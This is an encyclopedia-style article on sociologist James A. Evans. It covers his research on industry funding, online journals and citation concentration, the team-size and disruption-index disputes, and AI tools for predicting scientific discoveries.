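# James A. Evans: Career, Research and Views on Artificial Intelligence

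## Education and early research on industry and the internet in science, to 2012

James A. Evans is an American sociologist who studies how groups of people, especially scientists, think and make discoveries. He is the Max Palevsky Professor at the University of Chicago, where he founded and directs a research group called Knowledge Lab. He is also an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, and does research with a team at Google. On his University of Chicago page, he describes his subject as "the collective system of thinking and knowing".

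Most of Evans's work falls in two overlapping fields. The science of science is the quantitative study of how researchers work, using data on papers, citations, patents, teams and funding. When the physicist Sean Carroll interviewed Evans for his podcast on Preposterous Universe, he said the field's questions include whom scientists choose as collaborators and whether science is fast enough and bold enough. People have long argued about these questions, Carroll said, but researchers can now collect data on them. Computational social science is social research that uses large digital datasets, simulation and machine learning. The two fields overlap when the people studied are scientists, since publications provide a long record of who worked with whom, on what, and which earlier work they drew on.

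### Training

Evans received a BA in anthropology from Brigham Young University in 1994, as valedictorian of its college of social sciences. His honours thesis, in economics, was about the United Order, a communal economic system among Mormon settlers. While a student, in 1992–93, he co-founded and ran the Utah High School for the Performing and Fine Arts, a private school in Orem. According to his curriculum vitae, he created its academic programme, taught social science and set its financial policies. From 1995 to 1997 he was a research associate at Harvard Business School, where he ran social-psychology experiments for Kathleen McGinn and, for George Wu, gathered real-estate records to study how sellers behave.

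Evans entered Stanford's graduate programme in sociology in 1997 and completed his MA in 1999 and his PhD in 2004. All three members of his doctoral committee had employed him as a researcher. He built a database on careers in the early electricity industry for Mark Granovetter, known for his work on social networks, and compared plant and human biotechnology for Walter Powell, a sociologist of organisations. He wrote two articles with Gideon Kunda and the third committee member, Stephen Barley, who studied technical work. The articles, published in 2002 and 2004, were about why skilled technical workers become contractors and how they organise their time.

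The University of Chicago appointed him assistant professor of sociology in 2004. Over the next eight years, he studied how company money and the internet changed what scientists chose to work on or read.

### Industry funding in plant biology

The first of these projects began as his dissertation, *Sharing the Harvest: The Uncertain Fruits of Public/Private Collaboration in Plant Biotechnology*. It examined research on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small flowering plant related to mustard. Arabidopsis is a model organism, a species that many laboratories study so that their results can be combined. Because both university biologists and agricultural companies were interested in it, Evans could compare work on the same plant under different sponsors.

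The main article from the project, "Industry Induces Academic Science to Know Less about More", appeared in the *American Journal of Sociology* in 2010. According to the university's announcement, *Industry collaboration enhances academic science, sociologist finds* (2010), Evans mapped which of more than 18,000 research articles involving Arabidopsis shared themes, methods or citations. Articles on a popular problem form a dense cluster on such a map, while an article on a little-studied one sits at the edge. He then compared each article's position with its source of funding.

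Government-funded studies tended to cluster around related themes and theoretical hubs, while industry-funded studies moved further from these, towards new combinations of genes, new techniques and unexplored biological processes.

Evans attributes the difference to who provides the money and what they want from it. Scientists who work within the same theories as the applicant judge government grant applications, so applicants have little reason to depart from those theories. Companies want new and possibly profitable results and care much less about the theory behind them. Academic scientists who take company money therefore have a reason to try things that others in their field would not have asked for. The resulting body of knowledge covers more topics in less depth.

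AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science* summarises an earlier version of the argument, from 2006, which Evans set out as hypotheses. He predicted that industry would make academic scientists more exploratory, that government funding would make them more confirmatory, and that both effects would be larger for high-status scientists. He tested these hypotheses with publication data and fieldwork among Arabidopsis researchers. He found strong support for the claim about industry and more modest support for the claim about government funding.

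Comparing articles by funder cannot by itself show that the money changed the science, because companies may choose to support biologists who were already working at the edge of the field. Research far from the hubs is also not necessarily valuable. Evans himself wrote that industry sends research into "unknown, sometimes desolate, scientific territory", and some of that territory may never yield anything of value. He did not conclude that companies should replace public funders. He warned that as government support declined, the balance could shift too far toward industry, at the expense of theoretical depth and the slow work of confirming results.

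The sociologist Robert Merton had treated sharing as a defining feature of science, while companies have a reputation for secrecy. In a companion article, *Industry collaboration, scientific sharing, and the dissemination of knowledge* (2010), Evans used the Arabidopsis fieldwork to examine how far academic and company researchers fit those descriptions.

### Electronic journals and narrower citation

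Evans became much better known for *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship*, published in *Science* in 2008. The paper reported that as more back issues of journals came online, scholars cited newer work and fewer different articles. Most commentators had assumed the opposite when journals moved online in the 1990s and 2000s, expecting easier access to more research to widen what scholars read.

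Evans combined Thomson Scientific's citation indexes from 1945 to 2005, which record the articles that each article cites, with *Fulltext Sources Online*. From 1998, this directory listed which journals were available electronically, how far back, and whether through a commercial archive or free on the journal's own site. The combined data included about 26 million articles in journals that had come online by 2006, and another 8 million articles that cited them.

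Evans used panel regression with fixed effects, which compares each journal, or each subfield, only with itself at other times, so a permanent difference between a physics journal and a history journal, for example, cannot produce the result. The explanatory variable was the number of years of back issues available online in the previous year, when authors were presumably drafting their papers. Evans also controlled for the calendar year and for the average length and number of references of the citing articles. In the models of citation age, he added a measure of how old the words in article titles were, in case scientists cited newer work because they were studying newer topics.

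To measure concentration he used the Herfindahl index, which economists use to gauge how far a few firms dominate a market:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here each *s* is one article's share of all the citations. If four articles receive a quarter each, H is 0.25. If one receives 70 per cent and the other three 10 per cent each, H rises to 0.52. H reaches its maximum of 1 when every citation goes to a single article.

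The models gave these predictions for a journal or subfield starting near the average:

| Measure | Extra back issues online | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Average age of cited work | 15 years, commercial and free | from 5.6 years to under 4.5 |
| Different articles cited within a journal | 5 years, commercial and free | from 600 to 200 |
| Different articles cited within a subfield | 5 years, commercial and free | from 25,000 to 15,000 |
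| Different journals cited within a subfield | 5 years, commercial and free | from 19 to 16 |
| Concentration of citations within a journal (H) | 10 years, commercial | from 0.088 to 0.105 |

One more year of free back issues was associated with 14 per cent fewer different articles cited. Commercial availability consistently raised the concentration of citations, but free availability slightly lowered concentration within a journal while raising concentration on central journals within a subfield. Journals had an average of only 1.85 years of issues online, with a standard deviation of 5 years, so the larger scenarios were far from typical, and a 15-year increase was rare in the data.

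Evans argued that easier searching narrows what people cite partly because it removes the browsing that print requires. A reader looking for one article in a bound volume has to leaf past others, some of them old and only loosely related, and occasionally finds a useful one. An online search sorts by relevance or date and skips them. Hyperlinks then lead the reader to the papers that others in the field already cite. Because scholars treat citations as a sign of quality, small and nearly random differences between papers can grow into large ones. Evans drew the ironic conclusion that "one of the chief values of print library research is poor indexing". He also saw a drawback in faster agreement, since a finding that does not quickly join the consensus may be quickly forgotten.

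The regressions relate the availability of journals to citation counts. The data do not record how scientists browsed or searched, so the explanation based on that behaviour is an interpretation, though it fits earlier surveys of how scientists used libraries.

### The dispute over concentration

*Science* published four letters about the paper in January 2009. In one of them, *Literature Citations in the Internet Era*, Gingras, Larivière and Archambault (2009) argued that Evans's data did not warrant his conclusions. They wrote that scientists were relying more and more on older work and that citations were spreading over a larger share of papers and journals. Another letter, "To Each Citation, a Purpose", objected to inferring scientists' opinions from their citations, as did its lead author, Christopher von Bartheld, in the University of Nevada, Reno's *Professor challenges ‘Science’ on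 citation article*. A citation database does not record why an author cites a paper, and some authors cite a paper to refute it. A narrower set of references is therefore weak evidence that scientists are following prevailing opinion, although this objection does not affect Evans's regressions.

Larivière, Gingras and Archambault, who wrote the first letter, had already set out their evidence at length in *The decline in the concentration of citations, 1900–2007* (2008). They followed citations to more than 27 million papers, measuring the share of papers that were cited at all and the share needed to account for most of the citations. In medicine, 24 per cent of the papers published in 1990 received 80 per cent of the citations over the next two years; for papers published in 2005, the figure was 33 per cent. The share rose from 23 to 28 per cent in the natural sciences and engineering,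 and from 19 to 28 per cent in the social sciences. Only the humanities showed no trend. Citations in medicine and the natural sciences had grown more concentrated between the 1960s and about 1990, but citations became more dispersed in the years when journals went online.

Larivière and colleagues also calculated the Herfindahl index, the measure Evans had used, and found that it too had fallen. This is weaker evidence than the other figures, because the index drops almost automatically as the number of papers grows, and they attributed its fall to that growth.

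Evans answered the four letters together in the same issue. The strongest defence of his result was already in his 2008 paper, where he reported that the number of different articles scholars cited rose every year from 1965 to 2005. He claimed that the number would have risen further if the journals had stayed in print only. His models also include an upward trend in the age of cited work, separate from the effect of online access. The critics were describing the overall change in citations, while Evans was estimating how much online access had contributed to it. Both can be right if the growth of the literature spread citations out faster than online searching concentrated them.

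Larivière and colleagues conceded that they had not included online availability in their analysis and so could not rule out the effect. They thought it must be "either a marginal phenomenon or an artefact", given that most journals were online and the overall trend ran the other way. That inference is too quick, for the reason just given. They made a better point about timing, arguing that scholars take time to find, read and cite a paper and that Evans had not set a clearly defined interval between what was available and what authors cited. His control for the calendar year is another weakness. In the models of citation age it was a simple count from 1 to 40, which captures steady change. If citation habits shifted abruptly around 2000 for some other reason, part of that shift could be wrongly attributed to online access. The overall trend towards dispersion is well established, but the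 size of Evans's effect, and perhaps its existence, depends on assumptions that the critics did not test.

According to a 2008 post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, theory could support either side. If attention is scarce, readers will concentrate on papers that are already famous, but if finding an article takes almost no effort, they can look beyond those papers.

Larivière returned to the question fifteen years later. In *Uncited articles and their effect on the concentration of citations*, Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière (2023) found that part of the disagreement came from how researchers count citations. Researchers can take all the articles published in a year and count the citations they later receive, which includes articles that nobody cites. Or they can start from reference lists and look back, as Evans did, which leaves out uncited articles.

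They applied both procedures to journals indexed from 1980 to 2020, using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when every article has the same number of citations, towards 1, when a single article has them all. Concentration fell by 5 to 8 per cent under either procedure when uncited articles were included. It rose by 4 to 7 per cent when they used reference lists alone and left out uncited articles. The results differ because, as the literature grows, many articles that would once have had no citations receive one or two. These articles join the cited group as its least-cited members, which makes that group look more unequal even though citations are reaching more articles. The share of articles still uncited after ten years fell from 34 per cent of those published in 1980 to 11 per cent of those published in 2010.

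Kozlowski and colleagues conclude that citations are becoming more scattered, and this is better supported for the literature as a whole. Neither their study nor the one from 2008 tests the effect of putting a journal online, so Evans's critics have not yet directly checked his estimate.

The paper brought Evans recognition despite the dispute. The Council of Science Society Presidents honoured him in 2008 for work on the internet's role in scientific communication, and in 2010 the American Sociological Association's section on communication and information technologies gave the article its best-paper award. Chicago promoted him to associate professor with tenure in 2012.

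## Knowledge Lab and the study of how science advances, 2013 to 2022

By the time Evans received tenure, he had named his kind of research in "Metaknowledge", a 2011 review article in *Science* written with Jacob Foster, who did his postdoctoral work with Evans. They used the word to mean knowledge about knowledge: who produces findings, how, and what goes unstudied. Evans's work on company funding and online journals fits this description. He and Foster argued that electronic archives made such information available on a large scale, and that scientists could use it to decide which accepted findings to re-examine and which neglected questions to take up. In a later example, a 2019 paper in *eLife*, Evans, Valentin Danchev and Andrey Rzhetsky reported that centralised research communities were more likely to produce results that others could not replicate.

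### Knowledge Lab, university posts and funding

Evans founded Knowledge Lab in 2013. It applies computational methods to digital records of research and discovery to find out how knowledge grows, according to UChicago News' *Bigger teams aren’t always better in science and tech*. Evans has explained the need for it by pointing to funders such as the US National Institutes of Health, which spend billions of dollars through individual programme officers and, in his view, could not say what they fund as a whole.

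The John Templeton Foundation paid for much of the early work, and US defence agencies later became major funders. The main grants listed in Evans's curriculum vitae, which runs to 2019, are below. He shared several of them with researchers elsewhere, so his laboratory did not receive all of the money.

| Years | Funder | Project | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–16 | John Templeton Foundation | Metaknowledge Network | $5.3 million |
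| 2013–16 | National Science Foundation | Tracing influence and predicting impact in science | $498,118 |
| 2014–17 | Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | Big Machine Science | $4.5 million |
| 2015–17 | Air Force Office of Scientific Research | How far anyone can predict science and technology | $767,811 |
| 2018–21 | DARPA | Machine intelligence for novel discovery | $2 million |
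| 2018–21 | National Science Foundation | Teams as "innovation engines" | $550,000 |
| 2019–22 | Air Force Office of Scientific Research | Science of Science | $5.3 million |

Evans later told Carroll that he had received $20 million from the government to build "chronologically trained" language models. These models learn only from earlier work, so researchers can use them to measure how improbable a new paper or patent would have seemed beforehand.

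The sociologist Austin Kozlowski is the lab's assistant director, and Julia Koschinsky directs its strategic research. Knowledge Lab's *Team* page lists several dozen affiliated faculty, researchers, students and alumni, including Lingfei Wu and Dashun Wang, Evans's co-authors on the team-size study described below.

Evans became founding director of Chicago's master's programme in computational social science in 2015 and a full professor in 2016. He joined the external faculty of the Santa Fe Institute in 2018. He later became Max Palevsky Professor of Sociology and Data Science, a title that is absent from his 2019 curriculum vitae but appears in the University of Hong Kong's *Professor James A. Evans*, a biography from January 2026. According to his University of Chicago page, he also co-directs the Chicago Center for Computational Social Science. He belongs to the external faculty of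 the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna as well.

### Safe and risky research

The American Sociological Association's section on science, knowledge and technology gave Evans its Star-Nelkin award in 2016 for a paper on how scientists choose problems. Scientists who keep to established topics can publish steadily, while those who try something new may end up with nothing to publish. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn called this conflict between tradition and innovation the "essential tension". In *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013), which the *American Sociological Review* published in 2015, Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans set out to measure how scientists deal with this tension.

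They treated biomedical chemistry as a network in which each chemical is a point, and a link joins two chemicals that appear in the same article. They used an algorithm to sort the chemicals into clusters that researchers tend to study together, then classed the links in each new article. A "jump" introduces a chemical new to the network. A link between two known chemicals is a "bridge" if they belong to different clusters and a "consolidation" if they belong to the same one, and either kind can be new or a repeat of earlier work. A jump or a new bridge is a risky choice, and a repeated consolidation is the safest.

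The mix of strategies stayed stable for decades, even as the number of known chemicals grew enormously, and risky strategies remained rare. Innovative articles were more likely to be highly cited, but the extra reward did not make up for the greater risk of failing to publish. Prizewinners in biomedicine and chemistry took more of these risks than other scientists. Such risks may therefore make sense for someone seeking exceptional recognition, but not for someone who needs a steady record. The researchers had to estimate the risk of failure because a database of published articles does not include abandoned projects.

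When Carroll said he advises young scientists to be fairly conventional at first, Evans replied that people who do only conventional work early on will probably do it forever. He recommended keeping a varied set of projects, enough of which can "present conventional".

### Large and small teams

Evans's most debated work from this period is about team size. *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2019) compared the work of small and large teams in collections of 42 million journal articles from 1954 to 2014, 5 million US patents, and 16 million software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. The study is usually described as covering "65 million papers, patents and software products", which is the size of these collections, but its main analysis covers 24.2 million articles, 2.5 million patents and only 26,900 software projects.

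A citation count shows how much attention a work received but not what later researchers used it for. Wu and colleagues therefore used the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith had designed for patents. It sorts later papers into three groups:

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ)

Here nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the focal work but none of its references, nⱼ the number that cite both, and nₖ the number that cite its references but not the focal work. Suppose six later papers cite only the focal work, two cite both, and two cite only the references. Then D = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 2) = 0.4.

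D is 1 when every later paper cites the work but none of its sources, which the authors call disrupting, and −1 when every later paper cites the work together with its sources, which they call developing. A 1987 paper that introduced a model of self-organised criticality in physics scores 0.86. A 1995 paper on Bose–Einstein condensation, which contributed to a Nobel Prize, scores −0.58, because physicists who cite it nearly always also cite earlier work, such as Bose's and Einstein's.

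To check the measure, Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars to name disruptive and developing papers. The disruptive ones had an average D of 0.215 and the developing ones −0.011. The average for 877 Nobel-winning papers was 0.10, which is in the top 2 per cent of all papers.

Disruption fell with each additional team member. From teams of one to teams of 50, the average disruption percentile dropped by 70 points for papers, 30 for patents and 50 for software, while citations rose. The pattern held in about 90 per cent of disciplines, with engineering and computer science as the consistent exceptions. The authors attribute these exceptions to their database, which covers journals but not the conference papers that those fields rely on.

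The most widely repeated figure is that solo authors are 72 per cent more likely than teams of five to write a highly disruptive paper, as in Physics World's *Avoid large groups to be a disruptive scientist* (2019). The article's own wording suggests that comparison, but the figure actually compares solo papers with all papers. Of the solo papers, 8.6 per cent were among the most disruptive 5 per cent overall, and 8.6 is 72 per cent more than 5. For ten-author papers the share was 1.4 per cent, so solo papers were about six times as likely to be highly disruptive.

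Wu and colleagues also compared papers by the same scientist, in case different kinds of people join large teams. Disruption still fell as teams grew, after controlling for year and broad field. Small teams also cited older and less popular work and waited longer for recognition. Evans told UChicago News that large teams produce work "like blockbuster sequels", and that funders should support many small, disconnected projects, as a venture capitalist would, and expect most of them to fail. Funding alone may not be enough, since small teams with government funding scored no higher on disruption than large ones.

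A comparison of this kind cannot show that adding people makes a project less disruptive. In The Conversation, Mirta Galesic of the Santa Fe Institute raised the possibility that the stage of the work determines the size of the team, since a new idea may need one or two people and its later development may need hundreds. Evans's own example there fits this explanation well, since the more than 1,000 authors who reported the detection of gravitational waves were testing a century-old hypothesis of Einstein's.

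### Longer reference lists and missing ones

Most later criticism has been about the index. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2023), in *The disruption index is biased by citation inflation*, pointed out that scientists now cite far more papers than they used to, which pushes D towards zero regardless of the research itself. The average *Nature* article had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020.

Suppose the paper that scored 0.4 in the worked example had also cited one famous article, and that 20 other papers cite that article but not the focal paper. Then nₖ rises from 2 to 22, and D falls to 4/30, or about 0.13. If three of the six papers that cited only the focal paper also cite the famous article, they move from nᵢ to nⱼ, and D becomes about −0.07. The research and its influence are the same in every case. Large teams tend to cite more references, so this effect alone could produce at least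 part of the result.

Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, also objected to the use of percentiles. Most papers have a D close to zero, so a tiny difference in score can produce a large difference in rank. In Wu and colleagues' data, for example, the average D was −0.0009 for review articles and 0.0008 for the original research they reviewed, a difference of 0.0017 that separates the 46th percentile from the 77th. Petersen and colleagues analyzed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, using D itself rather than percentiles and controlling for numbers of references and citations. They found that the effect of team size was negligible and, if anything, slightly positive.

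Missing data cause a separate problem. If a database is missing a paper's reference list, nⱼ and nₖ are both zero, and the paper gets the maximum score of 1 if it has been cited at all. In *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (2024), Holst and colleagues argued that such records, which are most common for early years, explain a reported long-term decline in disruption. The reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), found a substantial decline even without these records. This exchange is about change over time and is relevant to team size only indirectly, because older papers also tend to have fewer authors.

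Wu, but not Evans, replied to Petersen and colleagues in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* (Lin, Li and Wu, 2025). Lin and colleagues traced the disagreement to how long each group counted citations. Petersen and colleagues had stopped five years after publication, while the 2019 study had used every year available. Using the same statistical controls, Lin and colleagues reproduced the positive effect of team size on disruption with a five-year limit and found a negative one with limits of ten years or more. The effect also changed from positive to negative when they scored the same 676,831 papers from 2005 after five years and again after twenty. This is a good answer to the 2024 analysis, since small teams' work takes longer to attract citations.

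It is harder to settle whether researchers should control for the number of references at all. If scientists in every kind of team now cite more, longer reference lists distort the comparison, and researchers should remove their effect. But if large teams cite more because they build more thoroughly on existing work, citing more is part of how team size affects disruption, and controlling for it hides a real difference. *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) describes this as a dilemma and finds some evidence for the second explanation.

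### The 2026 exchange

The dispute resumed in October 2026, when Huang and Xie rejected the 2019 result for scientific papers in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* (2026). They analysed 47 million publications and reproduced the original decline. Then they randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until these had reference lists as short as those of single-author papers. Disruption then rose with team size, whether they counted citations for two years or thirty, so the length of the citation period cannot explain their result.

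The deletion favours large teams, however. A single author who cites ten papers has presumably chosen the ten most relevant, whereas ten references drawn at random from a list of thirty will leave out many of the sources that later authors would cite alongside the paper. The paper then looks more independent of earlier work than it was. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deletion changes which references remain, and they do not claim to have isolated a cause.

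They also proposed a new measure, the One-Reference Disruption Index, or 1D. It calculates D against each reference separately and averages the results so that, unlike with D, a longer reference list doesn't automatically lower the score. Average 1D rose from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. Huang and Xie tested it on six collections of celebrated papers, including Nobel-winning ones, by checking how often a celebrated paper outscored an ordinary one. Chance alone would give 50 per cent. The celebrated paper scored higher 94 to 98 per cent of the time with 1D, and between 26 and 79 per cent of the time with the original index.

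Lin, Yang and Wu replied within the month, again without Evans, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026). They argued that 1D misclassifies important work as disruptive. The Bose–Einstein paper, their main example, scores −0.55 on the original index in their data and +0.61 on 1D. Of 511 Nobel-winning papers, 107 had negative scores on the original index, and 106 of these had positive scores on 1D.

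They traced this to how the score is calculated. If a paper has 100 citations and one of its references has 40, the score for that pair is (60 − 40) / 100, or 0.2, even when all 40 papers that cite the reference also cite the focal paper. A reference with fewer than half the focal paper's citations cannot produce a negative score. Most reference lists contain a few famous works and many obscure ones, so the obscure ones raise the average.

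1D is seriously flawed as a measure of disruption because a heavily cited paper will score well almost regardless of how later authors use it. That would explain why 1D identifies prizewinners so reliably. Large teams also receive more citations on average, so 1D could rise with team size for that reason alone.

Lin and colleagues then compared papers with the same number of references, a simpler test than deleting some references. Among papers with 20, 30 or 40 references, those with several authors were more likely than solo papers to be in the most developing 5 per cent, especially if they had ten or more authors. This supports the first half of the 2019 title, that large teams develop, but it is not direct evidence that small teams disrupt, because it covers only the developing end of the scale. The two sides also disagree about how D varies with the number of references. Huang and Xie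 found that it falls steeply as reference lists lengthen to about 30 and then levels off, while Lin and colleagues found no consistent trend.

### Crowded fields, divided editors and the meaning of class

In "Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science", published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2021, Johan Chu and Evans used 1.8 billion citations among 90 million papers to compare each field in years when it published few papers with years when it published many. In electrical and electronic engineering, the most-cited 1 per cent of papers received 8.6 per cent of citations when the field published about 10,000 papers a year, and 16.7 per cent when it published 100,000. As fields grew, the list of most-cited papers also changed less from year to year, and new papers became less likely to join it.

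Chu and Evans explain this by limited attention. Researchers who face more papers than they can read rely on the ones they expect colleagues to know, much as Evans had argued about online searching in 2008. In *Analyzing some concepts of immune regulation of the last three decades*, an immunologist with over fifty years in the field recognised the pattern, describing how accepted ideas become harder to challenge as the volume of research grows. Chu and Evans also report that new work in large fields is less disruptive, but that finding relies on the disruption index and is open to the objection about reference lists. Their results on concentration do not depend on the index, though they contrast with those of Kozlowski, Andersen and Larivière, who found citations spreading out across the literature as a whole once they counted uncited articles.

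Evans also applied these methods outside science. For "The Wisdom of Polarized Crowds", published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2019, Feng Shi, Misha Teplitskiy, Eamon Duede and Evans analysed millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science. They estimated each editor's politics from whether that person mostly edited liberal or conservative pages. Articles by a balanced mix of committed liberals and conservatives had higher quality ratings than those by like-minded editors or moderates. The effect was clearest for politics but also appeared in science. On discussion pages, the mixed groups argued at greater length and appealed more often to Wikipedia's rules. These editors chose which articles to work on and were willing to argue under shared rules, so the result may not hold for opponents whom someone else brings together.

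Austin Kozlowski, Matt Taddy and Evans studied changing ideas of social class in "The Geometry of Culture", published in the *American Sociological Review* in 2019. They used word embeddings, which represent each word as a point in a space with many dimensions and place words close together if people use them in similar contexts. Subtracting the position of "poor" from that of "rich" gives a direction that stands for affluence. The position along that direction of another word, such as the name of a sport or an occupation, shows how strongly writers associated it with wealth. They checked these positions against surveys of present-day associations and applied the method to millions of books from a hundred years. The things that marked a person's class kept changing over the twentieth century, but the relationships between dimensions such as affluence, taste and morality remained largely stable.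 Education was the main exception, becoming closely associated with wealth independently of its older connection with cultivated taste.

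## AI as a tool of scientific discovery, 2010 to 2026

Since 2010, Evans has also studied whether computers can help scientists decide what to investigate. He and Andrey Rzhetsky set out the idea in "Machine Science", a short article published in *Science* in July 2010. They pointed out that programs could already combine published findings with experimental data to suggest new uses for existing drugs or expose contradictions in the literature. They predicted that within a decade, such programs would need little human help to produce large numbers of hypotheses that automated experiments could test.

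*Science* had published a dispute the year before about how far automation could go. Critics of a robot that planned and ran its own yeast experiments argued that machines might do routine science but never the revolutionary kind. In *Make way for robot scientists*, the robot's builders accepted that nobody could automate revolutionary science yet, but replied that it was not impossible just because the critics couldn't imagine how it might work. They compared the problem to chess, where computers had improved slowly.

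In a letter answering Evans and Rzhetsky, *Machine Science: The Human Side*, the philosopher of science Leonelli (2010) argued that programs that search the literature rely on much human work. Curators have to decide, for example, when two names refer to the same gene. Leonelli had studied this work in the databases that *Arabidopsis* researchers use.

Google's AI co-scientist, a system close to the one Evans and Rzhetsky described, appeared in 2025, later than they had predicted. It proposes hypotheses, which several AI agents then criticise and rank. Khosrowi (2026) reports in *Automating Pursuitworthiness* that the system's top-ranked answer to a question about gene transfer between bacteria matched a mechanism that a team at Imperial College London had confirmed but not yet published.

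### Predicting discoveries

Programs that search the literature for new materials or drugs usually learn only from the content of papers. Sourati and Evans (2023), in *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence*, added information about who wrote the papers, because a discovery needs someone who is in a position to think of it. For example, a scientist who studies ferroelectricity, or reversible electric polarisation, is more likely to ask whether lead titanate is ferroelectric if they or a co-author has worked with it.

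Sourati and Evans built a network in which each paper joins all its authors to the materials and properties it mentions. A program then takes many random walks through the network:

1. It starts at a property, such as ferroelectricity.
2. It picks a random paper that mentions the property.
3. It picks a random author or material from that paper.
4. It picks another paper with the same author or material, and repeats the process.

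A step from one author to another represents a conversation between collaborators, and a step from an author to a material represents that author's experience. Few walks will cross between two fields that have no scientists in common.

In the main version of the method, Sourati and Evans treated each walk as a sentence, removed the authors' names and trained a word embedding on the result. Materials that often appear near a property in the walks end up close to it in the embedding, and the 50 closest are the predictions.

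To test the method, they gave it only papers published before a certain date and measured its precision, the share of its 50 predictions that scientists later took up. They compared the method with an earlier one that used only the text of abstracts.

| Test | Date of prediction | Candidates | Precision compared with text alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three electrical and energy-related properties | 2001 | 100,000 inorganic compounds | about 100% higher on average, up to 2018 |
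| Treatments for 100 diseases | 2001 | about 4,000 approved drugs | 43% higher after 18 years |
| COVID-19 | 2020 | therapies and vaccines | 3.6 to 3.8 times as high after a year |

The paper describes the COVID-19 result as an improvement of up to 400 per cent, which overstates it. After a year, 36 to 38 per cent of the predictions had entered clinical trials, depending on the version of the method, compared with 10 per cent of predictions based on text alone. That is an increase of 260 to 280 per cent.

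One of the successful predictions was progesterone, a female sex hormone. Very few earlier papers connected it with coronaviruses, but the random walks reached it through research on immunity and on differences in disease between men and women. Researchers later started two trials of progesterone, partly because COVID-19 was killing fewer women than men.

A COVID-19 prediction counted as correct once the treatment entered a trial, whether or not it worked, so the test measured how well the model predicted what scientists would study. The model also ranked scientists by how likely they were to discover a new thermoelectric or ferroelectric material, and 40 per cent of the top 50 did so within a year.

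Information about authors explains only part of the improvement. A version that left out authors and moved only between materials and properties still clearly outperformed the text-only method, and for photovoltaic materials it was competitive with the full version. Sourati and Evans suspect that vague words in titles and abstracts make the text-only method less accurate. Information about authors helped most when there was little research on a property.

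### "Alien" hypotheses

A model that predicts what scientists will do next may only save them time. Sourati and Evans therefore also used their model to look for "alien" hypotheses, their term for plausible ideas that no scientist is well placed to have. Evans thinks that AI that imitates scientists mostly competes with them, but that AI can complement them by thinking differently.

The information scientist Don Swanson had found such an idea by hand. One group of papers linked Raynaud's disorder, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes, to thick blood, and another reported that fish oil made blood less thick. Swanson suggested that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's, and later experiments supported the idea.

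Sourati and Evans's program scores each candidate on its plausibility, based on the text of earlier papers, and on its distance from the property in the network, measured through shared authors. A setting called β, which runs from −1 to 1, determines how the program combines the two scores. At 0, only plausibility counts. Negative values favour ideas that many scientists are close to, and positive values favour ideas that few are close to. At −1 or 1, the program ignores plausibility.

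As β rose, scientists became less likely to make the predicted discoveries, and usually took longer to make those they did. This shows that the program can avoid ideas scientists would soon reach themselves, but not that its own ideas are good. Since nobody had tested most of these ideas, Sourati and Evans scored them using existing scientific models. For thermoelectric materials, for example, they calculated part of the standard measure of how well a material turns heat into electricity. They could produce such scores for about 45 per cent of the properties.

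The average score did not drop much until β reached about 0.4, while the chance that scientists would make the discovery fell sharply when β was near 0. Values of 0.2 to 0.3 gave the best balance, and at moderate values the average score could exceed that of published discoveries. These results are calculated, and an idea that scores well may still fail in the laboratory.

Sourati and Evans acknowledge that scientists could use the system as a "scoop-machine" to make their rivals' next discoveries first. Khosrowi credits them with looking beyond research that would probably happen anyway, but warns that such systems can steer research as well as predict it. If scientists follow a prediction, it may come true because the system made it, which makes the system's accuracy harder to judge. Researchers still use the test data, for example in *Historical Anchors for Scientific Forecasting on Human-Aware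 Knowledge Graphs* (2026).

### The 2026 *Nature* study

In January 2026, Qianyue Hao, Fengli Xu and Yong Li of Tsinghua University in Beijing published *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* with Evans. They found that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, but that their papers cover a narrower range of topics. Evans had described a similar conflict between individual and collective benefits in his 2008 paper on electronic journals.

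The study covers 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It counts any AI method, from early machine learning to language models. To find papers that used AI, the researchers trained a language model on titles and abstracts, starting with examples from AI journals and conferences. The model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75 per cent of the total.

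Experts checked the model on 1,320 papers, and it achieved an F1-score of 0.875. This score combines precision (P), the share of flagged papers that really use AI, with recall (R), the share of AI papers that the model flags:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The score is high, but AI papers are so rare that if the model wrongly flagged one in every 500 ordinary papers, these mistakes would make up more than a quarter of all the papers it flagged. It wrongly flagged one geoscience paper that used the words "deep" and "representing". It also misses papers that used AI without mentioning it in the title or abstract. Yian Yin, who studies AI's effects on science, said in e-mc2.gr's *AI has supercharged scientists* that people have been trying for years to work out which papers use AI.

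The main results are:

| Measure | AI compared with non-AI |
|---|---|
| Papers per scientist each year | 3.02 times as many |
| Citations per scientist each year | 4.84 times as many |
| Time before first leading a project | 7.33 years, compared with 8.70 |
| Spread of topics in samples of equal size | 4.63% smaller |
| Engagement between papers that cite the same work | 22% lower |

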